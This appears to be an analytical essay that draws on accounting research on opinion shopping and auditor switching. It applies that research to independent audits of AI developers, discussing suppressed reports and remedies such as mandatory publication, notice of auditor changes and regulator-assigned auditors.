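Researchers have studied auditor switching after qualified opinions in financial auditing for decades. Chow and Rice's 1982 study, *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, found that American companies that had received qualified opinions changed auditors more often than those that had not. But companies that switched after a qualified opinion were no more likely to get a clean opinion the next year than those that kept their auditor.

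*Auditor Switches by Failing Firms* (Schwartz and Menon, 1985) found that companies close to bankruptcy changed auditors more often than healthy ones, but that among the failing companies, a qualified opinion made no significant difference to whether they changed. Financial trouble can cause both the qualification and the change, so a comparison that ignores it may overstate the effect of the auditor's opinion.

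The second result has a similar weakness, because the companies that changed auditors may have been in worse shape than those that stayed. Suppose 100 companies change auditors after a qualified opinion and 60 receive another one, and the rate is also 60% among companies that stayed. If 75 of the 100 would have received another qualified opinion from their old auditor, changing reduced the number of qualified opinions by 15, even though the two groups have the same rate.

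Lennox tried to measure this hidden benefit in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000). Using data on listed British companies, Lennox built a statistical model of audit opinions and predicted what each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about whether to keep its auditor. The companies would have received unfavourable reports more often. This suggests that they chose successfully, and that keeping a lenient auditor can be as much a part of opinion shopping as dismissing a strict one. The result depends on the model, because nobody can observe the opinion a company didn't get.

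Auditors' opinions on internal controls are closer to the services that accounting firms now sell for AI. Newton, Persellin, Wang and Wilkins examined such opinions on American companies in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (2016). They too found signs of successful opinion shopping, mainly where auditors faced more competition.

Investors seem to react more to news in an auditor's report than to the formal type of opinion. *Qualified Audit Opinions and Stock Prices* (Dodd, Dopuch, Holthausen and Leftwich, 1984) found that American share prices moved little when "subject to" opinions became public. These opinions usually concerned an uncertainty, such as a lawsuit, that investors may already have known about. *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports* (Menon and Williams, 2010) found that share prices fell when auditors doubted a company's ability to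 stay in business, and fell further if the report mentioned trouble in raising money. Such a warning normally leaves the opinion on the accounts unmodified.

### What carries over to AI

The same basic incentive exists in AI assurance. An AI developer pays its auditor and, if it dislikes a report, can look for another auditor next time. The possibility of losing the work can influence the auditor even if the developer never leaves.

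Few firms can search trillions of words of training data or test an AI agent properly, so a developer has fewer auditors to switch to. But an auditor with only three or four possible clients can hardly afford to lose one. Unlike a listed company with its yearly accounts, a developer can also replace an accounting firm with another type of reviewer, such as a consultant who gives no formal conclusion.

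The evidence on investors applies less well to customers of AI systems. Shareholders can sell within minutes of bad news, whereas a hospital that has built its records system around an AI assistant might need a year to replace the assistant. A qualified conclusion would have a quicker effect if customers' contracts attached consequences to it, such as a right to cancel or to switch off the affected feature.

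The biggest difference between listed companies and AI developers is that a listed company must have an audit and publish the result, while an AI developer often has no legal duty to do either. A developer without these duties can respond to an unfavorable draft report by ending the engagement or keeping the report private, so it has less need to find a more lenient auditor.

### Reports that never appear

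Suppose 100 developers of AI assistants each hire an auditor. Sixty receive clean conclusions and publish their reports. Forty receive modified conclusions, and only ten of them publish. The public sees 70 reports, of which 86% are clean, although only 60% of all 100 reports were clean.

If customers know that a report exists, they could in theory correct for this by assuming the worst when a developer doesn't publish it. Developers with a mildly qualified report would then publish it to distinguish themselves from those with worse reports. If customers don't know whether a report exists, they can infer almost nothing from a developer's silence. In the example, 930 developers publish nothing, and only 30 of them (about 3%) are hiding a modified conclusion.

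Developers can also choose to hire an auditor only if they expect to do well. Some reports are clean because the developer corrected its statement before the auditor signed, which is a good outcome. A high share of clean reports therefore doesn't prove that developers are suppressing reports with modified conclusions.

Published reports can't show how common suppression is, because they don't include the suppressed ones. Measuring it would require the number of engagements that auditors began, how each one ended and whether the client published the result. The accounting firms could supply these totals without naming clients. The outside reviews of Claude Opus 4.6 show that a developer will sometimes publish reservations, or a reviewer's decision not to assess a model, but they don't show how often developers withhold such results.

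Platform audits under the DSA must be published, and 35 of the 42 overall opinions in the first two rounds were negative. They are only a rough comparison for voluntary AI reports, because one failed obligation is enough for a negative opinion under the DSA. The voluntary reports could therefore look much better even if nobody withheld any.

### Remedies and their costs

**Compulsory publication** would deal with the problem most directly. But if it applied only to developers that chose to hire an auditor, some would stop hiring one, and others would ask for a conclusion on only a few safe claims. It works best with a duty to be audited on specified subjects, as under the DSA. Required audits are expensive for small developers, so a legislator might limit the duty to the largest developers or the riskiest uses.

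**Notice of auditor changes** is much less burdensome. When a listed American company changes auditors, it must tell the securities regulator within four business days. It must disclose whether the old auditor's reports for the last two years contained an adverse, qualified or disclaimed opinion, and whether the company and the old auditor had disagreed. The old auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account.

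Such a rule would have added little at X, where anyone could compare the two published audits. It would add much more for AI developers whose reports are private. It should also cover auditors who withdraw before signing, and developers should have to announce when an engagement starts. In the example above, customers would then know which 30 developers had hired an auditor and published nothing. The rule would mainly harm developers that came under suspicion after changing auditors for an innocent reason, such as price. They could explain the reason in the notice.

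Auditors would depend less on their clients if someone else appointed them. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that the DSA lets platforms choose their own auditors, subject to rules on conflicts of interest, expertise and long relationships with the same auditor. Those rules help stop auditors from getting too close to a platform, but do little for an auditor who loses the work after a critical report.

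The best evidence for this remedy comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who appointed the auditors.

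Judging an AI system is also harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. Random assignment from a short list could send a specialist in hiring tools to examine a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The developer would have to open its most sensitive systems to people it had not chosen, and the appointing body would need enough expertise to tell a good auditor from a bad one. A workable compromise might be for a regulator to approve a list of qualified firms, pick one for each developer and collect the fee. The developer could object to a firm over a conflict of interest or a security problem, but not over the firm's earlier conclusions.
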